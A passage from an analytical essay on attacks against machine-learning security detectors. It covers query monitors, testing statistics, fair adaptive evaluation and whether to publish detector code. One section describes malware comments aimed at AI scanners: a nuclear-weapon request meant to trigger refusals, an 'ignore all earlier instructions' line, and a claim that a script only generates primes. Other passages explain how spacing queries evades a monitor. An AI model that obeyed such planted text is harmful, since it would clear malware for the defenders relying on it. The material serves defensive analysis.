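Apruzzese and colleagues also examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending trained models that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only 5% tested on malware, phishing or network intrusion, while 63% used images. Just 20% experimented on a real system, and 27% never mentioned economics. Papers that did measure cost often left out human effort. The papers also used basic terms inconsistently. One paper's "white-box" attacker doesn't have the training data, and another paper calls an attacker with the same knowledge "gray-box".

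The survey stops at 2021, and some later work on malware answers part of the criticism by building altered apps and checking that they still run. The complaint about costs has held up better. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that a defender first estimate roughly how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. The defender then combines likelihood with damage to estimate the risk, and decides whether a countermeasure is worth its price. They accept that researchers should keep studying attackers with perfect knowledge, but think a company with a limited budget can reasonably start elsewhere.

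Companies have mostly given attacks on their models low priority. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about such attacks, and worried mainly about poisoning. When another team later asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, the general answer was "Why do so?" These replies are poor evidence that the risk is low, because many developers in a 2021 study said they had never thought about securing their models, which suggests that some companies had not weighed the threat.

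### Asking for a plausible threat

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* takes the argument a step further. Reviewers expect a new defence to withstand every attack, including ones that nobody has designed yet, but they accept a new attack if it works once under generous assumptions. In 2023 two major security conferences accepted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences. The paper wants researchers to show that a threat is plausible before they demand a defence inside the model, and it suggests three questions about any proposed attack:

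- What would an attacker need in order to carry it out?
- Would having those things point to a larger security failure, such as a data leak or weak passwords?
- Do existing security measures already deal with that failure?

It applies them to a 2023 attack on a model that hospitals could use to catch staff who look at patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the model's internals and hides a forbidden lookup among other lookups. But a hospital's IT staff would run such a model, so the doctor would have to get access to it and probe it without anyone noticing. The attacker would also need to know what other staff had looked at. Even with partial knowledge, the attack relied on knowing roughly 24,700 of the 82,498 lookups in a week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Someone in the IT department might know enough, but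 could bypass the detector.

The doctor would also see some of what colleagues do, so 140 is too low, but hardly by enough to close the gap. The objection is convincing for this hospital, but asking the same three questions about many malware and spam detectors leads to a different answer. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reviews four documented incidents and security tests. In three of them, attackers could query the model freely because its makers had designed it to allow this. For instance, the email security company Proofpoint put its model's scores in the headers of messages it scanned. Researchers collected the scores, trained a surrogate model on them and used it to design messages that evaded the real filter.

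The paper argues that when attackers have to probe a model, the probing gives defenders a chance to stop them. In its experiment, two standard attacks each succeeded in all 100 trials against an unmonitored image classifier hardened by adversarial training. The researchers then added the query monitor Blacklight, with a memory of 50 queries. It caught the gradient-based attack in 93 trials and the attack that used only the model's answers in 87. The second figure is more useful because an attacker who has the model's internals can practise on a private copy.

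The attacker could easily get round the protection by putting enough harmless queries between the probes. Each probe then dropped out of the monitor's memory before the next one arrived, and nearly every attack succeeded. Monitoring at least slows the attack down, because the attacker has to guess the size of that memory and send extra queries. The paper concedes that an attacker could also send only harmless queries, train a surrogate model on the answers and use it to work out the evasion offline.

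### Text planted for an AI analyst

Recent malware is a new test of the practitioners' view. Security teams have started using language models to read suspicious files, and some attackers now put text in their malware for those models to read.

In August 2026 the security company ESET reported a case it calls GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that downloads further malware. The group put a comment in the script, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, asking for help with making a nuclear weapon. Language models decline such requests, and ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) explains that the attackers hoped an AI scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. The trick required no knowledge of any particular model. The group's malware had also checked for ordinary analysis tools in other recent attacks,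 so the comment added to its existing precautions.

BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reports name no model or security product that the comment defeated. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes an earlier sample, from 2025, that contained an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions. According to Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless*, Check Point's own AI system flagged both the file and the attempt to manipulate the system. In spring 2026 the email security company Sublime Security found phishing messages padded with text too small for people to see, including a sportswear newsletter and a whole romance novel. The padding is the good-word attack of the early 2000s, used against a new kind of filter. Sublime's Luke Wescott said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor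 prompt-injection tricks* that the company had seen a few dozen cases in one week but had not seen the tactic work.

The best measurements come from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces planted text through four malware families and 84 samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A two-line comment at the top tells any AI reader that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) adds that Talos traced one such text to a named instructor who teaches security testers to imitate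 attackers.

Attackers evidently copied the trick from one another, as practitioners would expect. Something similar may have happened in June 2026 with Python packages that carried text about nuclear and biological weapons. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the source code of the worm involved had leaked in May, which makes it hard to tell who was behind later attacks.

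In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is too unreliable for an attacker with only one chance at a target. But adding the comment takes almost no effort, and an attacker who sent the file to ten companies with equally vulnerable scanners could expect to mislead three or four of the scanners. Whether the malware then did any damage would depend on each company's other defences.

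The tactic still seems uncommon in actual attacks. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) collected 405 malware samples that involve AI in some way, not just through planted text, and found 12 of them on the computers Unit 42's parent company protects. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or submissions by researchers.

### Content read as instruction

In a typical scanner built on a language model, software extracts text from the file and places it after a question such as "Is this program malicious?" The model reads both and writes an answer, and more software turns that answer into a verdict.

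The weakness is in the second step. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, and ESET notes that today's models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. A sentence inside the file can therefore affect the model as if the analyst had written it. Attackers have planted text to make the model report the file as clean or to provoke a refusal. ESET also describes a package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would reach its text limit before the malicious part.

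Fetterman proposes building scanners that always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. A statement in the file that it is harmless then makes it more suspicious, because ordinary software has little reason to address an AI scanner. Fetterman adds that defenders can always detect planted text because it has to be in plain language. This is true of text that gives orders, although searching for one known sentence fails once the attacker rewords it. The need for plain language helps defenders less against a hidden newsletter, which contains no orders and looks like ordinary writing.

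Since the separation between instructions and content is unreliable, the third step needs fixing too. If the software blocks a file only when the model answers "malicious", it will let a file through when the model refuses to answer. BugsToday recommends sending every refusal to further checks. This defeats GuardBreaker even when its text makes the model refuse. Analysts will have to spend some time on harmless files, because those about weapons or chemistry may also cause refusals. Checking refusals doesn't help when the planted text causes the model to answer "clean", so the defender also needs another check that the text can't influence.

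### What a second layer adds

Practitioners usually use several layers of defence. Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, told Help Net Security in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that some additional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. Layers add less protection the more often they fail on the same files.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of malicious files, and the system stops a file if either layer flags it. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer says nothing about the other, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In general, if each layer misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

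share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and 1 means both layers miss exactly the same files. With *m* = 10%, the results are:

| Correlation | Both layers miss | Second layer's miss rate on files the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of files that get through.

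Misses become correlated whenever some files are hard for both layers to detect. If 10% of malware uses heavy packing, and each layer misses 64% of these files but 4% of the others, each layer still misses 10% overall. If the layers' misses are independent within each group, 41% of the packed files and 0.16% of the rest get past both layers, or about 4.2% of all malware.

An attacker who notices the pattern will pack every file. Both layers then miss 41% of the malware, although neither has changed. A defender who measures correlation on past malware can therefore badly underestimate how many files will get through once attackers adapt.

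Both competitions suggest that detectors of the same general type share many blind spots. If seven detectors each missed 10% of pages independently, all seven would miss a given page once in 10 million times, yet four teams got every page past all seven. A single method also evaded every malware detector in 2020. These attackers searched for pages and files that would fool all the detectors, so the results show what a determined attacker can achieve rather than how often ordinary malware evades detection. But the evasive files in *EMBER2024* were real malware, and about 70 antivirus products had all missed them at first. If each product had missed half of all malware independently, the chance that all 70 would miss a given file would be about 1 in 10²¹.

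Layers help most when they examine different things. Rewording a Facebook post doesn't hide that the account is fake. A comment in a script may stop a language model from reading on, but it doesn't change what the script does in a sandbox. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of one of the June cases which found that signatures, behavioural rules and other conventional checks still worked. A second language model reading the same comment would be a much worse backup, because it might refuse for the same reason. Extra layers also add false alarms, as detectors run side by side do.

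### Crude tricks and unseen successes

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with the view that exploits can't be listed in advance, because a crude trick is an exploit too. Researchers already knew that language models could mistake content for instructions, but the edits they used to harden malware detectors, such as appended bytes and transplanted code, include nothing like a request for help with a nuclear weapon. If attackers can find exploits that defenders haven't prepared for by guessing, they need less skill than researchers who study gradients assume.

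Practitioners answer that a layered system doesn't need a complete list of exploits. A sandbox can catch a malicious script whatever comments it contains, even if nobody foresaw them. This argument is strong when a trick affects only one layer, but weaker when the malware also stays idle in a sandbox.

Known incidents probably also under-represent successful evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". But people report only the failures they notice, and a successful evasion raises no alarm. Talos searches for natural language written for AI readers, so it would not pick out malware whose padding a program had optimised against a detector. A crude edit also doesn't prove that the attacker used a crude method to find it. Anyone could append the text that fooled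 Cylance's product, but the researchers who found that text had first reverse-engineered the product.

Practitioners can reply that large criminal campaigns don't stay hidden for long, because victims report their losses and investigators recover the files. Mass attacks are therefore unlikely to evade detection regularly without anyone noticing. This argument is weaker for espionage against a few targets, who may never learn of the intrusion. Investigators who recover a file also can't be sure how the attacker made it. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could distinguish a calculated evasion from an educated guess, and say that for now the only way to be certain is to ask the attacker.

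## What testing can show about exploits nobody has found

Suppose a company hires people to attack its detector for a month, and they find no way past it. Someone who thinks exploits can't be listed in advance will say the testers may have looked in the wrong places. An engineer who hardens detectors will conclude that few exploits remain, provided the attacks were strong. A practitioner will ask whether any real attacker would spend a month on the problem. They disagree about how much a clean test proves, which statistics can determine exactly only when the tests are a random sample of what the detector will face.

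### The rule of three

Say a detector misses a share *q* of malicious files, and testers try it on *n* files drawn at random. The chance that it catches all of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *q*:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a detector misses nothing in *n* tests, its miss rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report operations without complications, for any *n* above 30. For a detector, 3,000 tests without a miss put the limit at 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, at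 most 5% of test series this long would have no misses. A single miss in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

A miss rate of 0.1% is still high if attackers can try often. If the miss rate is *q*, the chance that at least one of *m* independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ, which is 63% for 1,000 tries at a miss rate of 0.1%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.005%, and showing that the rate is this low would take about 58,000 tests without a miss. The true rate may be far below the limit shown by testing, but these tests alone can't establish that.

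Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule ignores everything known before the test. In their example, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%. But the old agent had a known risk of 0.15%, and an analysis that expects the new one to be similar gives a limit of 0.11%. Past experience with detectors is less reassuring, because many defences passed their makers' tests and then failed. Those failures mainly suggest that attackers' files don't resemble the test files, rather than that detectors miss more random files than the tests indicate. The rule of three can't correct for that difference between the files.

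### Why an attacker does better than a random try

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what happens to the limit when the mix of inputs changes after testing. They were concerned with software that shuts down nuclear reactors in an emergency. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of input, but one class gets only 6 of the tests. The limit depends heavily on how often that class occurs in use:

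| Share of inputs from the barely tested class | Highest failure rate compatible with the clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.2%, as in the tests | 0.1% |
| 10.2% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 39% |

The last row applies their formula to an attacker, who has no reason to keep the neglected class to 10% of inputs. If every input comes from that class, only its six tests count. For a class that nobody tested, the limit is 100%.

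Testers can address this by adding tests to the classes that have few. With 300 more tests in the neglected class, the limit in the middle row falls to 0.22%. To keep it at 0.1% against an attacker who can choose any class, testers would need about 3,000 tests in each of the five classes, or 15,000 in all. That is feasible, but it requires a complete list of classes, and the dispute is about whether defenders can write one. Attackers can also choose among the files within a class, as in the *REPLICANT* attack, which used code pieces that the defender had left out of training.

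An attacker's tries aren't independent either, because an attacker who sees the score fall keeps the change and builds on it, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. Persistence also helps attackers who can't see scores. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid workers tried to make a language model break its higher-priority instructions, refining their attacks as they went. Against a model hardened for this purpose, 0.4% of attempts succeeded. But the workers made about 52 attempts per task on average, and the model failed on 11.7% of tasks. A company that published only the 0.4% figure would give customers a poor idea of what a determined attacker can do.

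### Learning from the failures that testers find

Testers usually find some exploits, and how often each one turns up is informative. If nearly every success repeats a known trick, few common tricks are left to discover. If most successes are new, many remain. I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing:

chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests.

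Suppose 2,000 test attacks produce 40 successes by nine different tricks, four of which appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test attack succeeds by a new trick is 4/2,000, or 0.2%.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose this figure as a guide to when software is ready for release. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but it can easily be too low in a particular case. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 50 tests, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 57% of runs. They also stress that the result depends on who does the sampling. Reports from trial users give an estimate for users, and random inputs from a testing program give one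 for that program, but neither gives an estimate for attackers.

Testers can also mislead themselves by choosing when to stop. A detector that misses 0.1% of files has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. If its makers start over after every failure without fixing the detector, they have a better than even chance of passing all 3,000 within 14 attempts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, establishing that this chance was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions.

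Their guarantee holds only if the mix of tasks stays the same or changes in a way the testers know. They point out that if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, the problem would be "hopeless", because past trials would provide no information about future ones. An attacker who moves to inputs that nobody tested can cause such a change. The method also counts all failures equally, so a very rare but disastrous one can remain.

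Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from each test by measuring how close it came to a failure. They estimated the probability, however small, that each prompt would draw a harmful answer from a language model, and extrapolated from the ten highest values. With 900 prompts they forecast the worst result among 90,000, and for misuse 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. Testers of a malware detector could similarly record how far above the threshold each malicious file scored. But the simulated attackers in the study drew all their prompts from the same source and didn't adapt, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who find a better method.

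### How fast testing and repair reduce the risk

The rule of three treats the detector as fixed, but testers normally report what they find and engineers repair it. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, uses a simple law for this process. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, takes the failure rate of a large system after *t* hours of testing and repair to be about

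*K*/*t*,

where *K* reflects the initial quality of the code. Anderson uses the law to argue that, under ideal conditions, opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally.

The law comes from adding up many flaws that differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose random testing triggers a particular flaw *λ* times an hour on average. The chance that it survives *t* hours undiscovered is e^(−*λt*). If it survives, it causes *λ* failures an hour, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

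*λ* · e^(−*λt*).

After long testing, common flaws contribute little to the failure rate because engineers have almost certainly removed them. Very rare flaws remain but seldom cause a failure. A flaw contributes most when *λ* = 1/*t*, meaning testers would expect to have met it once by now. Its contribution is then 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, conclude that a program that started with *N* flaws has a failure rate of at most *N*/(e*t*).

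Five flaws, each ten times rarer than the one before, are enough to show the pattern. The figures are expected failures per 10,000 hours of use:

| Testing triggers the flaw once per | After 100 hours of testing | After 1,000 hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 100 hours | 36.8 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 hours | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 hours | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 hours | 0.1 | 0.1 |
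| All five | 47 | 4.7 |

With more testing, each flaw's contribution to the failure rate eventually falls very fast, but rarer flaws then become the main source of failures, so ten times the testing reduces the total rate only tenfold. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, derive the same behaviour for large systems in general and find that it matches bug records from commercial software.

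Halving the risk therefore requires doubling the total testing time. A defender who has tested for 10,000 hours must test for another 10,000 to halve the failure rate, and 20,000 more to halve it again.

Attackers can divide the same work among many people. Suppose the makers of a detector with *K* = 1 have tested it for 10,000 hours, so that further searching turns up one exploit per 10,000 hours on average. If 1,000 attackers then spend 10 hours each, any one of them has about a 0.1% chance of success, but together they search for as many hours as the defender did. On average they will find one exploit between them, and the chance that they find at least one is 63%. If the defender doubles the testing to 20,000 hours, that chance falls to 39%. Getting it below 5% takes about 195,000 hours of testing. If a successful attacker sells or shares the exploit, the others can use it too.

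This calculation assumes that attackers search the same places as the testers and equally well. Brady and colleagues observe that a testing team soon stops finding much, and that the next tester often finds important bugs quickly because people test what they know. Anderson adds that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. Looking elsewhere can have a large effect. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, considers a toy program with two equally long branches, one of which gets 99% of the tests. If users divide their time evenly between the branches, the upper limit on the failure rate is 17 times higher than before. If attackers use only the neglected branch, the same formula gives a factor of about 34.

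Anderson also describes a case in which testing barely helps. A system has a million flaws, and each takes a billion hours to find on average, so an attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, but there is only a 0.1% chance that these include the one the attacker finds. The failure rate hardly changes, because about 999,000 flaws remain. The *K*/*t* law doesn't yet apply to such a system, because it describes programs after testers have had time to remove the more common flaws.

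### Whether the law fits trained detectors

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one flaw leaves the others unchanged, that the mix of inputs is stable, and that engineers correct every flaw as soon as it causes a failure. Anderson's version also requires many independent flaws. These are reasonable simplifications for an operating system, where an engineer can repair a faulty line and leave the rest alone. A trained detector has no faulty line to repair, so its makers usually add the missed file to the training data and train again, which can change the score of every other file.

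The toy mail filter shows how retraining can let through a fraud that the filter used to catch. It flags any score above 5, and the fraudulent message scores 7, with 2 of those points coming from "claim". Suppose an insurance company starts using the filter. "Claim" appears in so much of the company's legitimate mail that retraining lowers the word's weight to 0. The fraudulent message, unchanged, now scores 5 and reaches the inbox.

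*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses "security regression" for malware that a detector caught before an update but misses afterwards. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which criminals bring back old malware after a detector trained only on new samples can no longer recognise it. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model may also fail under attack on an input where the old one withstood it. Monthly retraining had this effect in the *REPLICANT* test.

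The law would still roughly hold if a few repairs introduced new flaws. Bishop and Bloomfield show that a flaw introduced at time *t*_c contributes at most 1/(e(*t* − *t*_c)) to the failure rate at time *t*, which after long enough is almost the same as for an original flaw. But if a detector's makers retrain it every month, any flaw created by the latest update has had at most a month of testing, and years of testing earlier versions don't count. The risk would then fall between updates and jump at each one. Defenders can limit the jumps by rerunning every known exploit before releasing an update and by keeping signatures for malware they have already seen, but neither measure protects against modified versions.

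Flaws in a detector are also far from independent. This can help the defender, because one repair may close thousands of gaps. The law predicts that an attack's successes will decline slowly, but when Jurečková and colleagues repeatedly hardened a detector, they stopped abruptly after three rounds. Correlation helps the attacker when the common cause is still unknown, as with the text that fooled Cylance's product. Anderson gives the similar example of the processors that protect cash-machine PINs, which few outsiders studied for some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed.

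The records that support the *K*/*t* law come from ordinary software, so its formula can't be relied on to predict a detector's failure rate. Its more robust lesson is that a defender's hours of testing mean little unless compared with how many hours attackers will spend and where they will spend them.

### Designing a fair adaptive test

If the tests can't be a random sample of future attacks, testers have to produce the attacks themselves and make them as strong as they can. Published evaluations often still don't do this. An example from October 2026 concerns privacy rather than evasion, but the error is the same. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct the faces of people whose photographs trained a recognition model. Researchers commonly test a proposed defence against one standard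 attack at its published settings. Smith and colleagues kept the same models but changed the quantity the attack optimises and made its steps ten times larger.

On one set of faces, these simple changes increased the share of successful reconstructions by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the model. The largest increases were among the defences with the best reported protection. The share rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for NegLS, which suppresses the gradients that the attack follows, and from 15.1% to 45.9% for a rival defence, TL-DMI. NegLS therefore looked better than TL-DMI under the standard attack but was clearly worse under the adapted ones. Testing with only a fixed attack can lead a buyer to choose the wrong product as well as to overrate it.

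The measured success rate also depended on which recognition model was used to check whether each reconstructed face matched the right person. For one group of images, the usual model found a match in 43.0% of cases and a differently trained model in 90.1%. Scano and colleagues found the opposite problem, overcounting, in evasion tests that count broken programs as successes.

A fair test of a malware detector would go as follows:

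1. **Set the false-positive rate.** The testers choose the threshold using one set of recent harmless files, check it on another, and don't move it afterwards. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 harmless files without a single alarm.
2. **State what the attacker knows.** A detector whose makers distribute it to customers should face an attacker who has taken it apart.
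3. **State the budget.** This includes queries, computing time, and hours of skilled work.
4. **Build the attack for this defence.** The testers study how the defence works and attack whatever it relies on, including the extractor. They also run the attack on an undefended detector, because an attack that fails there reveals nothing about the defence.
5. **Hold something back.** The defender trains without some kinds of edit, and the attacker then uses them. This measures resistance to changes that the defender didn't prepare for.
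6. **Count only working files.** An altered file counts as a success only if it still does its harm in a sandbox.
7. **Pay people to attack.** The workers in *IH-Challenge* usually competed for a bounty of $510 on each combination of model and task.
8. **Fix the stopping rule in advance.** The testers report every series they ran, and both the share of attempts and the share of files that succeeded.

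The result could then read, for example, "Attackers with access to scores, 500 queries per file and 200 hours of paid work got 14 of 400 working files past a detector that flags 0.1% of harmless files." Readers can compare these attackers with the ones they expect.

The attacker's computing budget is the most contested item. Nasr and colleagues make it ample because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of processors can break it within a day. Practitioners object that most criminals would never use that much computing power. Reporting success at several budgets serves both purposes and also guards against relying on one type of attacker. Two defences that instruct language models to ignore planted commands let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of attacks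 from an automated search. Human contestants beat one of these defences 265 times and the other 178 times.

If such a test finds no exploits, that is good evidence that attackers with similar skill, knowledge and money will struggle to find one. It doesn't give a miss rate for all attackers, because nobody knows what share of possible attacks the testers covered.

### Observations that would move each view

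The view that exploits can't be listed in advance can be tested if defenders record every kind of change they expect before each test, and independent reviewers then check whether the list covered each successful exploit. If several years of well-paid attacks on detectors in actual use produced nothing outside the lists, the view would matter little in practice. If unlisted kinds kept appearing, the view would be stronger. Exploits of listed kinds would count against the engineers instead, because the defender expected them and still failed to stop them. A stricter version of the view holds that a defender can never be sure. Refuting that would take a certificate covering everything an attacker can do to a file, including what happens before the extractor reads it, because even a clean record wouldn't be enough.

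Engineers would have a much stronger case if one detector resisted edits that its makers had left out of training, kept that resistance through a year of updates, and flagged no more than 0.1% of harmless files throughout. So far, researchers have mostly achieved these results separately. The engineers' case would weaken if criminals could easily get round a hardened detector by switching to changes that its proof doesn't cover, such as packing or deletion. To find out, researchers could record how long attackers take to get past each new version and whether they need the malware's source code. If neither changed after hardening, the hardening would have added little protection, even if the proof were correct.

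Practitioners would have to change their minds if calculated evasion proved common in successful intrusions. To find out, investigators would need a random sample of intrusions that came to light through stolen money, ransom demands or leaked data, because the best evasions produce neither alerts nor doubtful cases for a detector to flag. They could then remove the parts of each malicious file that do nothing and score it again. A large rise in the score would suggest that someone had added those parts to lower it, but wouldn't show whether they had calculated what to add or guessed. Padding that matches the output of known attack programs would be stronger evidence of calculation. If investigators examined hundreds of such intrusions and found almost nothing but stolen passwords, copied tricks and switched-off scanners, the practitioners would be right about where most defenders should spend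 their money first.

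## The case for publishing a detector's code

A company's own testers tend to look where they expect trouble, so letting outsiders examine the detector can uncover more exploits. Advocates of publishing the code argue that it helps defenders more than attackers, because serious attackers will study the detector anyway, while many people who could help fix it can't examine it unless its makers let them.

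### What there is to publish

People speak loosely of publishing a detector's code, but the code is only one part of a detector. In the toy mail filter, the parts are as follows:

| Part | Example from the filter | What an attacker can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | the program that finds the words and adds up their weights | which features count, and what the extractor might misread |
| Trained weights | "prize" 3, "meeting" −1 | how each change will affect the score |
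| Threshold | 5 | how far the score has to fall |
| Training data | the labelled messages | enough, together with the code, to train a close copy |
| Hand-written rules | "never flag mail from our own staff" | which exceptions to imitate |
| Test results | share of each kind of spam caught | which kinds often get through |

The source code of ordinary software shows nearly everything about how the program behaves, but two mail filters with identical code can give opposite verdicts on a message if they have learned different weights. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, note that an untrained model is not enough for analysing a trained one. Code alone therefore gives limited help to both attackers and reviewers. If either group also has the weights and the threshold, it can find out exactly which files the detector misses.

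ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open-source safety tools for online platforms, relies on this distinction in *Open by Design*, which argues that visible code doesn't give malicious users what they need, because the tools detect, label and route content without containing the signals that a particular platform looks for. One of the tools, Osprey, originated at the chat service Discord and runs automated rules. A platform can use the public engine and keep its own rules private. In slides from 2026, ROOST adds that smaller platforms often can't afford commercial safety tools or get access to them, so a culture of secrecy leaves them with weaker protection.

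### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument for openness comes from cryptography. In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The modern version is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A key is a short secret that an army can replace quickly if the enemy learns it. Replacing the whole system means new equipment and new training for everyone who uses it, so it is unwise to rely on keeping it secret.

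A detector's trained weights are the closest thing it has to an encryption key, but an attacker doesn't need to know them exactly. A slightly wrong key is normally useless for reading a message, whereas the spammer who practised on a home-made filter had slightly wrong weights for "meeting" and "regards" and still picked the right words. Because approximate weights can be enough, retraining the detector on similar files doesn't reliably keep the attacker out.

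Advocates can conclude that keeping the weights secret is poor protection. A sceptic can answer that Kerckhoffs's principle assumes the system has a secret key, and that a detector without one may have no protection left once everything is public.

### Security by transparency

Hall, Mundahl and Park call the approach that most security specialists now favour "security by transparency". They concede that if a company builds the best system it can and then keeps the design private, attackers may need longer to find a way in. But they object to making secrecy the main protection, which they say gives the company false confidence and weakens systems in the long run because fewer people can find and report flaws.

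Advocates of openness hope that flaws are easier to find when many people can examine the code. Programmers call this idea Linus's Law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Companies now often pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and conferences publish papers describing attacks. People who find flaws can still give the maker time to prepare a fix by reporting them privately first and publishing later, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

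Hall and colleagues also want makers to publish a threat model, a statement of which attackers a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which threats it doesn't cover. The makers of a monotone detector, for example, could state that it withstands attacks that add content but not attacks that delete it. A buyer could then see the need for another defence against packed files.

The advocates' main case study is anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from data about people. Organisations once considered it enough to justify publishing sensitive records. From the late 1990s, researchers repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data, including records released by AOL and Netflix. These published attacks made organisations more cautious, and other researchers developed differential privacy, which allows precise reasoning about some of the risks. The case supports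 the advocates' claim that makers can overrate a protection until outsiders test it. But researchers could test this one because the companies had already released the data, and the companies' users lost privacy as a result.

Publishing an AI system's full details can make it less useful for its purpose, a problem for which Hall and colleagues find no good parallel in security. Many AI systems optimise a measurable stand-in for what their makers want, and people who know the measure can game it. Detectors have this problem, since a spammer who reads that "meeting" counts −1 knows to add that word. The argument from ordinary security therefore supports outside testing and the reporting of flaws more firmly than it supports publishing trained weights.

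### EMBER and Endgame's reasons for releasing it

The best-known attempt to make malware detection more open came from the security company Endgame, which joined Elastic in 2019. Researchers had previously struggled to compare detectors. PE-Miner, a detector from 2009, was designed to catch over 99% of malware with fewer than 1% false alarms, but its developers never published the harmless files they used and kept many of the features confidential. Other researchers therefore could not properly compare their own detectors with it.

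Adobe released a free malware classifier based on seven features. Critics suspected that it had mostly learned to tell Windows's own files from everything else, because most of its harmless training examples were Windows files. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) ran it on their own test files and found a very high false-positive rate and a low detection rate. They could test it only because Adobe had published the trained classifier.

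Their own release, the Endgame Malware Benchmark for Research, covered 1.1 million Windows programs. The training set had 900,000 files, split equally among malicious, harmless and unlabelled, and the test set had 200,000, half of them malicious. For each file, Endgame published its features, any label, the month it first appeared and its hash, a fingerprint that identifies the file. It also published the code for extracting features and a trained model, so that anyone could score new files.

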